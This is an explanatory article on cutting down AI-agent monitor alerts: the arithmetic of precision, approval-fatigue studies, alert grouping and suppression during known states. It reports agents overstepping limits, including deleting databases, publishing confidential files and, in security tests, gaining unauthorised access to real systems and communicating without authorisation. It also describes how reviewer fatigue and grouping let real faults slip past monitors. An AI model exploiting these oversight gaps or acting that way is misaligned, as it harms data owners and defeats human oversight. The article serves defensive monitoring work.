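# Reducing AI agent alerts before they reach people: grouping, suppression, automated checks and severity tiers

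## What agent alerts are and why most need no action

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task. It runs commands, edits files and sends requests to other systems, and it uses the results to choose its next step. An agent run is one attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final result. Some runs cause harm, such as when an agent deletes a database it mistook for a test copy, or puts a confidential report on a public website because the upload to the internal drive failed. A company with thousands of runs a day can't have a person watch each one, so it uses monitors, which are automated checks (fixed rules, statistics or other language models) that read agent runs and raise alerts. An alert is a message that a run or an action may need attention. It is actionable if the person who gets it should respond, for example by stopping the run, correcting the agent's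 work or repairing the damage.

Most alerts need no action, and there are usually more of them than the available people can read. Better monitors help, but less than one might expect, because much of the problem is that real faults are rare. Alert reduction means cutting the number of alerts that reach people without discarding the few that matter.

### What one alert contains

OpenAI runs a monitor of this kind on its customers' agents. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a set of classifiers (models that sort what they read into categories) that examine both the reasoning and the actions of OpenAI's Astra models and can halt work that appears unauthorized. OpenAI's developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, lists the situations of concern as transfers of or access to sensitive data, and destructive changes. The monitor works asynchronously, meaning it runs alongside the agent and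 doesn't hold actions for approval, so an action may be over by the time an alert goes out.

OpenAI's servers first send a webhook, a short automatic message, to an address the customer has registered. It contains the alert's ID but none of its details, so the customer's software uses the ID to fetch the alert. OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* lists the fields returned: a time, the model's name, the IDs of the request and response, whether OpenAI registered a block, a category and a reason. The four categories are potentially unintended data transfer, potentially unintended data access, potentially unintended destructive activity, and "other". The reason only restates the category as a sentence, and it is empty for customers whose data OpenAI does not retain.

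The person who receives the alert learns only that a particular request may have involved improper access to data, not which data or what the agent did to trigger the flag. To find out, they have to look up the request in their own records, read through the agent's actions and compare them with what the user wanted. A value of "true" in the block field means that OpenAI registered a block, but the run may have continued for a while afterward, and the block doesn't undo anything the agent had already done.

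According to OpenAI, a flag means that the agent's actions need review, but it does not establish that the agent went against its instructions or that the user broke a policy. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* gives users the same explanation and advises them to compare the findings with what they intended and to leave the task stopped if they are unsure. OpenAI also warns that the system will occasionally flag legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks.

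A wrong flag can interrupt an agent's work as well as take up someone's attention. When API requests let OpenAI recognise a continuing conversation, the monitor can stop the agent, and the API offers no general way to resume. Other API requests produce alerts but no automatic stop.

### False, duplicate, or true with nothing to do

An alert may need no action because it is false, meaning the monitor flagged a run that had no fault. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete last month's test databases, and the agent does so. A monitor that gives too much weight to the deletions and too little to the request will flag destructive activity. The reviewer then has to read the whole run to rule out a fault, which can easily take longer than confirming a real one, because confirmation requires finding only one bad command.

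Other alerts are accurate but duplicate an earlier alert about the same problem. Some duplicates come from delivery. OpenAI tells developers to prepare for repeat deliveries of the same webhook, so one alert can arrive twice. Agents also cause duplicates by retrying. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier can block a risky command, after which the agent usually looks for another way. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the product goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A monitor that raised one alert for each block could therefore send a person twenty messages about a single session. Separate runs can also produce duplicates when they share a cause. For example, one expired password in a common configuration file can set off alerts from hundreds of agents within an hour.

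Other alerts are true and new but still leave a person with nothing to do. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of software on a shared computing cluster) and queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs in progress. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic writes that in incidents like this one, Claude either found a safer path by itself or checked with the user. When Claude found a safer path, an alert about the attempt would be accurate, but there would be nothing left to stop or repair. Such cases may not be rare. At Gusto, which uses this mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block.

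Deliberate testing also produces true alerts that need no response. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, described a monitor that reads OpenAI's own coding sessions after they end and sends suspicious ones to people. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity over tens of millions of runs. Many of these correctly flagged misbehaviour that staff had provoked on purpose during red-teaming, to see what the agent would do.

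These cases need different remedies. False alerts need a better monitor or a second check that catches the mistake, and duplicates need grouping. A true alert that requires no action is still worth recording, because ten blocked attempts at the same deletion in one week may point to a fault in the agents' setup, even if no single attempt was worth interrupting someone for.

### Why rare faults make for poor precision

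Precision is the share of alerts that are actionable. Three quantities fix it:

- The fault rate, $p$, is the share of runs that have a fault needing a person.
- Recall, $r$, is the share of those faults that the monitor flags.
- The false-positive rate, $f$, is the share of sound runs that the monitor flags anyway. For this arithmetic, a run is sound if it has no fault that needs a person.

Out of $N$ runs, $Np$ have a fault, and the monitor flags $Npr$ of them. The remaining $N(1-p)$ runs are sound, and the monitor flags $N(1-p)f$ of those. Dividing the useful alerts by all the alerts gives

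$$\text{precision} = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}$$

$N$ cancels out. A company that doubles the number of its runs keeps the same precision and gets twice as many alerts.

In a hypothetical company, agents make 5,000 runs a day, and on a typical day 20 of these (0.4%) have a fault that needs a person. The monitor catches 18 of the 20, a recall of 90%, but it also flags 498 of the 4,980 sound runs (10%). Each flagged run raises one alert, so there are 516 alerts a day, of which 18 are actionable, a precision of 3.5%. The reviewer has to deal with almost 28 false alerts for every actionable one.

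A monitor that catches nine faults in ten and clears nine sound runs in ten is decent. Its precision is still poor because there are 249 sound runs for every faulty one, so even a small error rate on the sound runs produces far more false alerts than real ones. The assumed rates are not far from those of a real first filter. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in Anthropic's tests, the fast first stage of Claude Code's classifier wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. People often confuse "the monitor catches 90% of faults" with "90% of the monitor's alerts are faults", but at the example company the 90% in the second statement is about 26 times too high.

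Improving recall barely helps. If the monitor caught all 20 faults, precision would rise from 3.5% to 3.9%. Almost all the leverage is in the false-positive rate, as the same company's figures show when recall stays at 90%:

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | All alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 498 | 516 | 3.5% |
| 5% | 249 | 267 | 6.7% |
| 2% | 100 | 118 | 15% |
| 0.5% | 25 | 43 | 42% |

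The table assumes that recall stays constant from row to row, but a monitor that flags less usually misses more real problems.

Units matter when reading published error rates. Anthropic's figures count single actions, whereas the example counts whole runs. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of sound actions, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 10% of sound runs with ten actions and about 63% of those with a hundred. A low false-positive rate per action can therefore still produce too many alerts for a team whose agents work for hours. Real errors are surely not independent, since a monitor that wrongly flags one command will tend to flag similar ones, which lowers the share of runs flagged and increases the number of duplicate alerts.

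Real figures for precision are scarce, but Anthropic has published something close to one. In May and June 2026, it took sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review and used a model to regrade them for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had requested the action. This grading identified serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where people approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those where the classifier approved them. These percentages depend on the model's grading, and they probably leave out some milder cases that a reviewer would have wanted to act on, because "serious" started at damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Even so, they are of the same order of magnitude as the example company's figure, at a few per cent of what was flagged.

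Suppose the example company has one reviewer, who can read 60 alerts a day. That allows eight minutes per alert in an eight-hour day, which is not long if each alert gives only a category and an ID. If the reviewer picks 60 of the 516 alerts at random, they will see an average of about 2 of the 18 actionable ones a day, and none on roughly one day in ten. On an average day, about 16 actionable alerts go unread and the monitor misses another 2 faults, so nobody looks at about 18 of the day's 20 faults, even though the monitor catches 90% of them.

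### What repetition does to the reader

Nine reviewers could get through 516 alerts a day, but that wouldn't solve the problem, because a reviewer would read the sixtieth alert less carefully than the first. The best evidence for this comes from approval prompts, the messages in which a coding agent asks its user for permission before running a command.

Anthropic reported the largest test of this in August 2026. Through a research vendor it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the purpose and not on their own projects. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approval ran nothing harmful,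 since only the displayed text had changed.)

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier behind Claude Code's "auto mode", which reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused 6 that it had allowed. So 110 commands got past both, and adding these testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

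People also got worse as they went along. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is usually called approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly approve harmless requests stop reading them. But fatigue can't fully explain the poor results, because around five in six testers let a plainly dangerous command through before they'd had much time to tire. Some may have already had the habit of approving requests unread from their ordinary work, and some may have cared little about a codebase that wasn't theirs. Anthropic doesn't separate these explanations in its write-up. It also doesn't describe how the experimenters chose when to show the planted prompt, so the decline is a bit less certain than the overall result.

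In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. An earlier post by the company put the figure at 93%. On their own, these figures are little evidence of carelessness, though they are often quoted as proof of it. If only 3% of commands deserved a refusal, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97%. Likewise, a perfect reviewer at the example company would dismiss 96.5% of alerts. The planted commands are much better evidence because the right answer is known. Users' responses to plans in Claude Code are also more informative than the 97% figure. When Claude presents a plan for approval instead of a single command, users reject 39% of them. Plans are probably more debatable than commands, so the two rates needn't match, but the gap still suggests that people read requests and push back when they are rare and substantive.

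Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, since the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, with some overlap, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For instance, the prompt for an innocent-looking setup script doesn't show the code inside the script. An alert that contains only a category and an ID has the same weakness. A reviewer who can't tell from the alert whether it matters has to either do the full investigation or guess.

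*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards for the same coding agent. One sends five actions to a human reviewer for approval, and the other sends hundreds, most of them routine. Each routine request uses up some of the limited attention the reviewer will need for a dangerous action, and by the three-hundredth approval the reviewer is clicking through. If this is right, extra alerts waste effort and also make people less likely to recognise a real fault that reaches them, even though most people would call the second guard safer because a person reviews more actions. An attacker could exploit this, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points to work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

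The direction of Anthropic's result probably carries over from approval prompts to alert queues, but its size probably doesn't. An approval prompt interrupts someone who wants to get on with their own work and who must decide on an action that hasn't happened yet. A reviewer reads alerts as their job, perhaps with eight minutes for each, and the alerts concern runs that a monitor has already flagged as suspicious. Such a reviewer would probably catch more than 13.6% of the real faults, but 58 fruitless alerts a day would probably still affect how they read the other two.

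The other reservation is that Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The weak human performance is easier to believe than the classifier's result. The programmer Simon Willison, who has long been wary of the security of coding agents, accepted it at once. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) wrote that confirmation fatigue is real, but noted that the classifier would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. The classifier's 89% catch rate deserves more caution because it comes from commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent test of an earlier version of auto mode, used tasks in which the limits of the user's permission were deliberately ambiguous, and the classifier missed far more than Anthropic had reported.

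The solution is to reduce the 516 alerts automatically before the reviewer starts. A team can first group alerts that share a cause, so that one expired password produces one item. Next it suppresses alerts that are expected in a known state, such as a planned test, by recording them without notifying anyone. A verifier, a second automated check that runs only on alerts already raised, then decides which of the rest go to a person, and the team sorts those into severity tiers by how bad each problem is and what anyone can do about it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a comparable sequence in the company's internal checks, with four automated layers, from probes of the model's internal activity up to an automated investigation, followed by the human response. Each of these steps can also drop some of the 18 real faults, so the team has to search samples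 of the filtered-out alerts for serious ones, and then review which alerts ever led anyone to act.

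## Grouping alerts that share a cause

Grouping alerts by cause is riskier than dropping duplicates because it depends on a guess about the cause. When OpenAI's servers deliver the same webhook twice, both copies carry the same alert ID, so the customer's software can drop the second without losing anything. A team that shows a reviewer 100 alerts as a single item assumes that they all have the same cause and that the reviewer's decision is right for every one of them.

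Alerts that share a cause can look different. If a password expires, one agent may set off an alert about failed logins, while another sets off an alert about a data transfer because it tried to send its file by a different route. The alerts aren't duplicates, but one fix resolves both. *Dependency Aware Incident Linking in Large Cloud Systems* (2024) distinguishes incident aggregation, which clusters the incidents that one failure caused, from incident linking, which checks whether two incidents are related, whether they are duplicates, or whether one caused the other.

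At the example company, 300 of the 498 false alerts come from three defects in its checks and tools:

- The company renamed its test databases. One monitor rule still looks for the old names, so it flags routine cleanups as deletions of production data (180 alerts a day).
- A search tool returns "no matches" for valid queries. Agents then look through folders they would normally leave alone, and the monitor flags improper access (70 alerts).
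- The password for an internal file share has expired. Agents keep retrying their uploads, and the monitor flags a suspicious data transfer (50 alerts).

None of these 300 runs has a fault that needs a person, though somebody should repair the three defects.

### Fingerprints

The cheapest way to group alerts is by fingerprint, the set of fields that decides whether two alerts count as the same. Software compares those fields and puts alerts with identical values in one group. This takes almost no computing, and a reviewer can see exactly why two alerts ended up together. It does need a monitor that fills in the fields consistently. For the renamed databases, the fingerprint might be:

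| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Monitor | destructive activity |
| Tool | database client |
| Error type | production data deleted |
| Agent version | 4.2 |
| Task type | cleanup |

All 180 alerts have these values, so they form one group. If the team adds the run ID, each alert gets its own group, because each comes from a different run. The run ID is useful for narrower jobs, such as collecting twenty blocked commands from one session. Alertmanager, the part of the open-source monitoring system Prometheus that sends notifications, also groups alerts by the labels the team lists. Prometheus' *Configuration* describes a special value that groups by every label, which effectively turns grouping off, and warns that few teams will want it.

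Leaving out a field causes the opposite problem by grouping unrelated alerts. Without the tool as a field, the group would also include alerts about cleanup runs that deleted files from customers' cloud storage. Those alerts are more likely to be real because the renamed databases didn't cause them, but they would arrive under a heading the reviewer has learned to dismiss.

It is harder to decide whether the fingerprint should include the agent version. If it does, every upgrade starts new groups, and the reviewer has to look at old problems again. If it doesn't, alerts from a fault that the upgrade introduced can be added to an old group. I would guess most teams are better off including the version, since upgrades are a common source of new faults and the extra reading lasts only a day or so.

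A monitor's own categories, such as OpenAI's four, are usually too broad to serve as a fingerprint, so a team has to take the tool and the error type from its own logs. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that provokes failures in AI agents and sorts them by cause. In a set of 961 failures, 264 fell into the broad category "incomplete", and the system divided those 264 among 163 groups. For example, some agents had planned an action without taking it, and others had done the research but never written the file.

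### Waiting times and time windows

Prometheus' *Alertmanager* gives the example of a network failure that cuts half the copies of a service off from their database. Each copy raises an alert, so hundreds arrive at once. If the team groups alerts by cluster and alert name, the engineer on call gets one notification that still lists every affected copy. The team also has to decide when to send that notification.

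Three settings control the timing. With the defaults, if the first alert in a group arrives at 9:00, Alertmanager waits 30 seconds and then sends one notification covering everything that has arrived. If another alert joins the group at 9:02, Alertmanager reports it five minutes after the first notification. If nothing new arrives but the alerts stay active, it sends a reminder after four hours.

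These defaults suit servers, which tend to fail in bursts. The renamed databases produce an alert about every eight minutes around the clock, so a five-minute interval would send the reviewer more than a hundred updates a day about one group. A daily summary would make more sense. For other alerts, even 30 seconds is a long wait, because an agent deleting files can run several more commands in that time. Alertmanager lets a team set different waits for different alerts, so alerts about destructive activity can go out immediately.

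Alertmanager can also cap the number of active alerts with the same name. Once a name reaches the cap, Alertmanager drops new alerts with that name and keeps only a count. This stops a flood of alerts, but nobody can check later whether one of the dropped alerts was different.

Timing can also suggest a shared cause, since one failure often sets off many alerts within minutes, but it is weak evidence on its own. If the example company's 516 alerts arrived at random through the day, about 97% of the real faults would share a ten-minute window with at least one false alert. Grouping by time window also misses causes whose alerts are spread over a longer period, such as the renamed databases.

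*Knowledge-aware Alert Aggregation in Large-scale Cloud Systems* (Kuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses time windows only to limit which alerts are compared. Its ten-minute windows start every five minutes, so a failure that straddles the end of one window falls inside the next.

### Traces and dependency maps

A trace records a run as a tree of operations, called spans. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), each span has an identifier, a kind (such as a tool call or a handover to another agent), a status, a start time and a duration. A typical run has tens to a few hundred spans. Software can follow the tree upward from two alerts and find that both come from the same failed tool call, even if one concerns a login and the other a data transfer.

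This works only if the tracing is complete, and only for alerts within a single run. The 50 runs that hit the expired password have 50 separate traces. To connect them, the team needs a map of what its runs depend on, including passwords, tools, configuration files and services.

A replay by Grafana Labs, which sells monitoring software, illustrates what such a map can add. The company's *Knowledge Graph as context for LLMs* (2026) describes a customer who had begun putting whole chunks of data into a field that Grafana's log search indexes. The number of distinct values in the field rose from about 2,700 a day to more than 86,000. The index outgrew its servers' memory, the servers crashed and restarted about every 48 minutes, and searches slowed down. The alert fired on the slow searches, three steps away from the cause. By then the customer's own searches had also become slow and resource-intensive,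 and the large number of these queries was the most visible thing in the data.

Grafana Labs had Claude Opus 4.8 investigate the alert 16 times with only the raw monitoring data. In 10 attempts, the model attributed the alert to the query storm and concluded that the system was recovering on its own. It found the real cause once. When it also had access to Grafana's map of services and their dependencies, it found the cause in 15 of 16 attempts. Two other models graded the answers and were not told which setup had produced them.

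Grafana Labs sells the map and chose this incident because it expected the map to help. On a second incident, where the decisive evidence was a log line that the map didn't contain, the model was right in 8 of 16 attempts with the map and 7 of 16 without it. These results are good evidence that a map helps when it contains the cause, but they give little indication of how often it does contain the cause. InfoQ's *AI Root Cause Analysis Shifts from Model Reasoning to Context Engineering* (2026) reports a growing view among engineers that the choice of data now limits this work more than the model's reasoning does, and the results fit that view.

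For grouping, the 10 wrong answers are more worrying than a failure to answer. A model that attributes the alerts to the query storm would group them under the wrong cause, with a note that nothing needs fixing.

### Text similarity

Similar wording might connect two alerts that have no shared field or known dependency. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups the texts whose numbers are close. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that does this for the individual steps of agent runs. Each step needs only one embedding, which takes little compute, so the system can cover millions of steps. Sending each one to a large language model would be too expensive.

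Users of Taxi found several shared causes this way. One cluster of nearly identical login failures came from a single revoked credential. In another, agents kept trying to use a program that wasn't installed. A third contained searches that returned nothing because a tool silently mishandled valid search patterns. The agents often worked around the broken search and finished their tasks, so no single run looked faulty. These are anecdotes, and Dar gives no error rate for the clusters, but they show that grouping by similarity can reveal a cause nobody had thought to write a rule for.

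Similar wording, though, often reflects a similar subject rather than a similar cause. Dar tested Taxi on 10,515 runs in which agents reviewed possible security flaws in code. The embedding clusters sorted steps by what the code was about, such as database queries or redirects. Sorting them by what the agent was doing required hand-designed text patterns. An embedding could likewise put a real alert about a customer database next to a false one about the same database.

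One cause can also produce alerts that share almost no words. Kuang and colleagues describe a failure that began with low voltage on a storage drive and led to alerts about blocked disk operations, an unhealthy node, an abnormal storage cluster and finally a drop in connections to a different service. An engineer can follow that chain despite the different wording.

It is safer to leave an alert ungrouped if it matches no existing group, because a rare and serious fault may resemble nothing the team has seen before. Taxi's text patterns work this way, leaving a step unassigned if nothing matches, but its embedding clusters assign every new step to the nearest cluster, however far away it is.

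### Models that infer the cause

The most expensive method asks a language model whether two alerts have the same cause. Kuang and colleagues built a hybrid system, COLA, that saves the model for uncertain cases. For each pair of alerts, $a_1$ and $a_2$, it first computes

$$\text{score} = \max\{P(a_1 \mid a_2),\ P(a_2 \mid a_1)\} - 3.5\,d$$

Here $P(a_2 \mid a_1)$ is the share of time windows containing $a_1$ that also contain $a_2$, and $d$ is a distance between the alerts, learned from how past failures spread between services and scaled from 0 to 1. If the score is positive, COLA treats the pair as related. Since a probability can't exceed 1, a positive score requires a distance below about 0.29, however often the two alerts occur together. The remaining pairs go to a language model, which compares summaries of the company's written procedures for the two alerts. These procedures list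 possible causes and effects, which gives the model more information than the alerts' titles would.

The researchers evaluated COLA on about 500,000 alerts from a large cloud provider, training on January to May 2023 and testing on June. They compared it with two general-purpose algorithms (FP-Growth and DBSCAN) and four earlier research methods. The F1 scores below, where 1 is perfect, combine the share of a method's joined pairs of alerts that belong together and the share of all pairs belonging together that it joined.

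| Method | Dataset A | Dataset B | Dataset C |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN | 0.240 | 0.247 | 0.289 |
| AlertStorm | 0.438 | 0.448 | 0.442 |
| OAS | 0.468 | 0.469 | 0.521 |
| FP-Growth | 0.531 | 0.514 | 0.467 |
| LiDAR | 0.568 | 0.632 | 0.662 |
| iPACK | 0.661 | 0.621 | 0.633 |
| COLA, examples in the prompt | 0.672 | 0.664 | 0.645 |
| COLA, fine-tuned model | 0.908 | 0.930 | 0.901 |

Adding a language model made little difference until the researchers fine-tuned it on the company's own alerts. With only examples in the prompt, COLA scored about the same as the best older methods. The model was small by today's standards, and a current one would probably need less training, but a team without its own labelled examples shouldn't expect scores above 0.9. Timing mattered much more than the distance between services. Removing the information on which alerts occur together reduced the fine-tuned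 system's score to about 0.55, while removing service distance lowered it by only 0.02 to 0.07. The researchers attribute that small effect to gaps in their service map, which was built from past failures and couldn't cover new services.

All three datasets come from one provider, and the researchers had to rebuild the competing methods from their published descriptions. Both limitations can affect scores considerably, as results for iPACK show. iPACK groups duplicate support tickets by connecting customers' complaints to incidents inside the cloud, and its developers reported F1 scores of 0.871 to 0.935 on three datasets from Microsoft's Azure. Kuang and colleagues got 0.62 to 0.66, but they used only the part of iPACK that links incidents, and they applied it to alerts instead of tickets. Both sets of scores may be accurate, but a score on one system doesn't reliably predict the score on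 another, and agent alerts differ more from the data in either test than those data differ from each other. *Triage in Software Engineering* (2025), a review of this research, also describes GRLIA, which groups related incidents as they arrive and so avoids the delay of grouping them afterwards.

The time needed to compare pairs grows quickly with the number of alerts. COLA took an average of 7.4 seconds per pair. At that rate, comparing all 132,870 pairs among the example company's 516 alerts one after another would take about 270 hours. Comparing only alerts that arrive within ten minutes of each other would leave roughly 1,800 pairs and take under four hours, but it would miss slow causes, whose alerts arrive further apart.

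ProbeAgent groups AI agent failures using written explanations of their causes. A language model first explains what the agent did wrong in each failure, at what point, under what condition and what would have corrected it. The system then embeds these explanations and links similar ones, using a model to judge borderline pairs. Because the explanations describe causes, similar wording is a better sign of a shared cause than it would be in raw alerts.

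When similar failures are linked in pairs, failures A and C can end up in the same group with nothing in common, because each resembles B. ProbeAgent therefore checks each group as a whole and splits it unless its members are, on average, clearly more similar to each other than any of them is to a failure outside the group. When Huang and colleagues removed this check, the number of groups fell from 505 to 23, and one group held 650 of the 961 failures. Agreement between the group descriptions and a model's judgment of new failures fell from 91.8% to 78.0%. Removing the model that judged borderline pairs left agreement almost unchanged, at 92.1%. Once a model has explained each failure, a team can probably skip the model's check on borderline pairs but still needs the check on whole groups.

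Careful grouping may not shorten the queue much, since those 505 groups contain fewer than two failures each on average. But the researchers were looking for varied failures across 22 combinations of models and agent software, and a company that runs similar tasks all day should see far more repetition. The researchers' explanations are also less certain than they sound. To test 119 of them, the researchers built new tasks that kept the suspected cause and changed the setting. Of these explanations, 48 recurred in none of the new tasks, and only 20 recurred often enough to count as a habit of the agent. An explanation that doesn't recur may still be right about the original run, but it is a poor basis for grouping alerts.

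Other research tries to find the step where a run went wrong, which would let a team group runs by their first error. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines this step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. The usual benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs by agents built on GPT-4o, an older model (*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, 2026). *FALAT* (2026) searches backward through the dependencies between steps. It finds the exact step in 46.0% of runs from automatically generated agent systems and 29.1% of runs from hand-built ones. Claude Sonnet 4, the best single model in the comparison, finds it in 38.8% and 18.9%, respectively.

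Newer models are presumably better, but they still disagree. *ReCast* (2026) used GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to find the root-cause step in 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766, about half. Two agreed on another 346, and people had to settle the remaining 384.

A plain text search of Who&When found a common failure pattern not captured by these labels. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, report that 45% of the failures from hand-built systems ended when the model provider's content filter crashed the run and the surrounding software then put out a final answer that no agent had written. The crash may not have caused all of those failures, but it makes the scores on that half of the benchmark hard to interpret. Given this result, it is worth searching the logs for common error messages before paying for a model to explain each run.

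### Splitting one cause and merging two

A fingerprint is enough to group the alerts from the example company's three defects, but it also wrongly groups a serious real fault, a cleanup agent's deletion of a customer's database, with 180 false alerts. The deletion alert has the same monitor, tool, error type, agent version and task type as the false ones. The three groups now hold 301 alerts and the other 215 stay separate, which leaves 218 items, 17 of them real faults. A reviewer who reads 60 at random will see between four and five real faults on an average day, up from two. But the reviewer will probably dismiss the group containing the database deletion after reading two or three of its alerts.

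Adding the database's name to the fingerprint would separate the real fault from the false alerts, but it could also split the false alerts into one group per test database. The monitor can't identify the real fault, because the rule that should distinguish test data from production data is the broken one.

This error barely lowers the usual scores. The group of 181 alerts contains 16,290 pairs, and only the 180 that include the real fault are wrongly grouped, so about 99% of the pairs are correct. A team comparing grouping methods should therefore also count how many known real faults each method hides among false alerts.

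Splitting one cause into several groups usually does less harm than merging separate causes, since each extra item adds about eight minutes of review. But when the reviewer can't finish the queue, extra items can leave real faults unread. If a narrower fingerprint kept the eighteenth fault from being wrongly dismissed but split the three causes into 14 groups, the reviewer would still see slightly more real faults on average. With 15 or more groups, they would see slightly fewer. This comparison treats an unread alert and a wrongly dismissed one as equally bad, which understates the harm of merging, because an unread alert is still in the queue.

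Dar suggests some signs that a cluster needs changing. A cluster probably mixes several behaviours if the members furthest from its centre describe a different activity from those in the middle, or if it holds a large share of all the data. Two clusters whose centres nearly coincide may be one behaviour that the algorithm has split.

Showing reviewers the right details about a group can limit the damage when alerts are merged wrongly. The group should show the number of alerts and the most severe one, since the first to arrive may be the least important. Rootly's *Alert Grouping*, the documentation for a commercial incident tool, describes a design that pages people for the lead alert and adds later matches silently. This prevents repeated pages, but a harmless lead alert can then hide a serious one that arrives an hour later.

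Closing a group should close only the alerts already in it. The group should reopen if alerts start arriving much faster or if their content changes, for instance when a new customer's name or an unfamiliar command appears. A rate check won't catch the deleted customer database, because a group that averages 180 alerts a day will vary by a dozen or more by chance. A content check might catch it if it compares the database's name with a current list of customers. Reviewers also need a way to remove an alert from a group, and the software should save the correction so that similar alerts stay out the next day.

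Fixing the monitor's rule would do more than any of this. Once it recognises the new names, the 180 false alerts will stop, and the next deletion of a customer's database will appear as a separate item.

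## Suppressing alerts during known states

Every night from 1:00 to 3:00, a testing team at the example company tries to make its agents misbehave. It plants fake passwords in files, hides hostile instructions in web pages and records which agents fall for them. On a typical night the monitor raises 61 alerts about these runs. Sixty need no response, because the team provoked the behaviour and is already studying it. The other reports a real fault, in which a test agent found a working login that somebody had left in its settings and used it to copy a list of real customers into the test folder.

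Grouping doesn't shorten this part of the queue, because the team varies its tests on purpose. The company can suppress these alerts instead, which cuts the queue from 218 items to 157 but also hides one of the 17 real faults in it.

On average, this is an improvement. The reviewer still reads 60 items picked at random but now sees about six real faults a day instead of between four and five. But the alert about the customer list, which had a 28% chance of being among the 60, now has no chance of being read. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the hidden fault is, which the averages don't show.

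### Which states count, and when they end

A known state is a good reason to suppress alerts only if software can tell when it begins and ends.

| State | Sign that it has begun | Sign that it has ended |
|---|---|---|
| Planned maintenance | Start time in the maintenance calendar | The engineer closes the job, or the planned end passes |
| New deployment | Message from the release tool | A fixed period passes, such as an hour, or the team goes back to the old version |
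| Provider outage already reported | Notice on the provider's status page, plus failures in the company's own test calls | The company's test calls succeed for ten minutes |
| Deliberate test | Label that the test software puts on each run | The run finishes |
| Fault with an open repair ticket | Someone links the ticket to a group of alerts | The ticket closes, or its expiry date passes |

The end of a known state is usually harder to detect than its start. Engineers have a reason to announce the start of maintenance, because alerts will otherwise interrupt their work, but nothing interrupts them if they forget to announce the end. Most of these states therefore also need a time limit.

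Deployments are the riskiest state on the list, since muting everything for an hour after an upgrade would hide alerts when they are most likely to be real. A safer approach is to mute only the alerts caused by the deployment itself, such as those for runs interrupted by a restart.

A closed repair ticket shows only that somebody believes the repair worked, so if the same alerts arrive afterwards, they should reach people immediately. The example company could also open tickets for its three known defects and suppress those groups, but this would remove only three items from the queue. It would also remove any remaining chance that a reviewer notices the deleted customer database among the alerts in the largest group, so the company leaves all three groups in the queue.

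For tests, suppressing alerts by a label on each run is better than suppressing them by time alone, which would also mute ordinary agents working at 2:00. But the label only shows that a run began as a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes Claude models that reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in these tests, and objects that Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after a similar breakout at OpenAI. In a letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Greg Casar pointed out that an internal team at OpenAI had seen models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, but nobody escalated the significance of this. Security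 tests are meant to produce strange behaviour, which probably makes real incidents easier to overlook.

### Silences, inhibition and minimum durations

The simplest mechanism is a timed silence. Someone enters a start time, an end time and conditions on the alert's labels, such as "environment equals test". According to Prometheus, Alertmanager sends no notification for an alert that meets all the conditions of an active silence. Grafana's *Configure silences* specifies that a silence doesn't interrupt the evaluation of alerts, so only the notification is missing. Grafana also has mute timings, which can repeat on a schedule and so suit a nightly window better than a new silence every evening.

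Silences work best for faults that last. If a server is still down when its silence ends, the alert is still active and Alertmanager sends a notification then. An agent's deletion, however, is over in a second. If it happens at 2:10 and the silence ends at 3:00, Alertmanager will normally have marked the alert as resolved by then and won't send a notification, so a reviewer learns of the deletion only by looking for it. A silence on agent alerts therefore needs to end with a message reporting the alerts that arrived during it.

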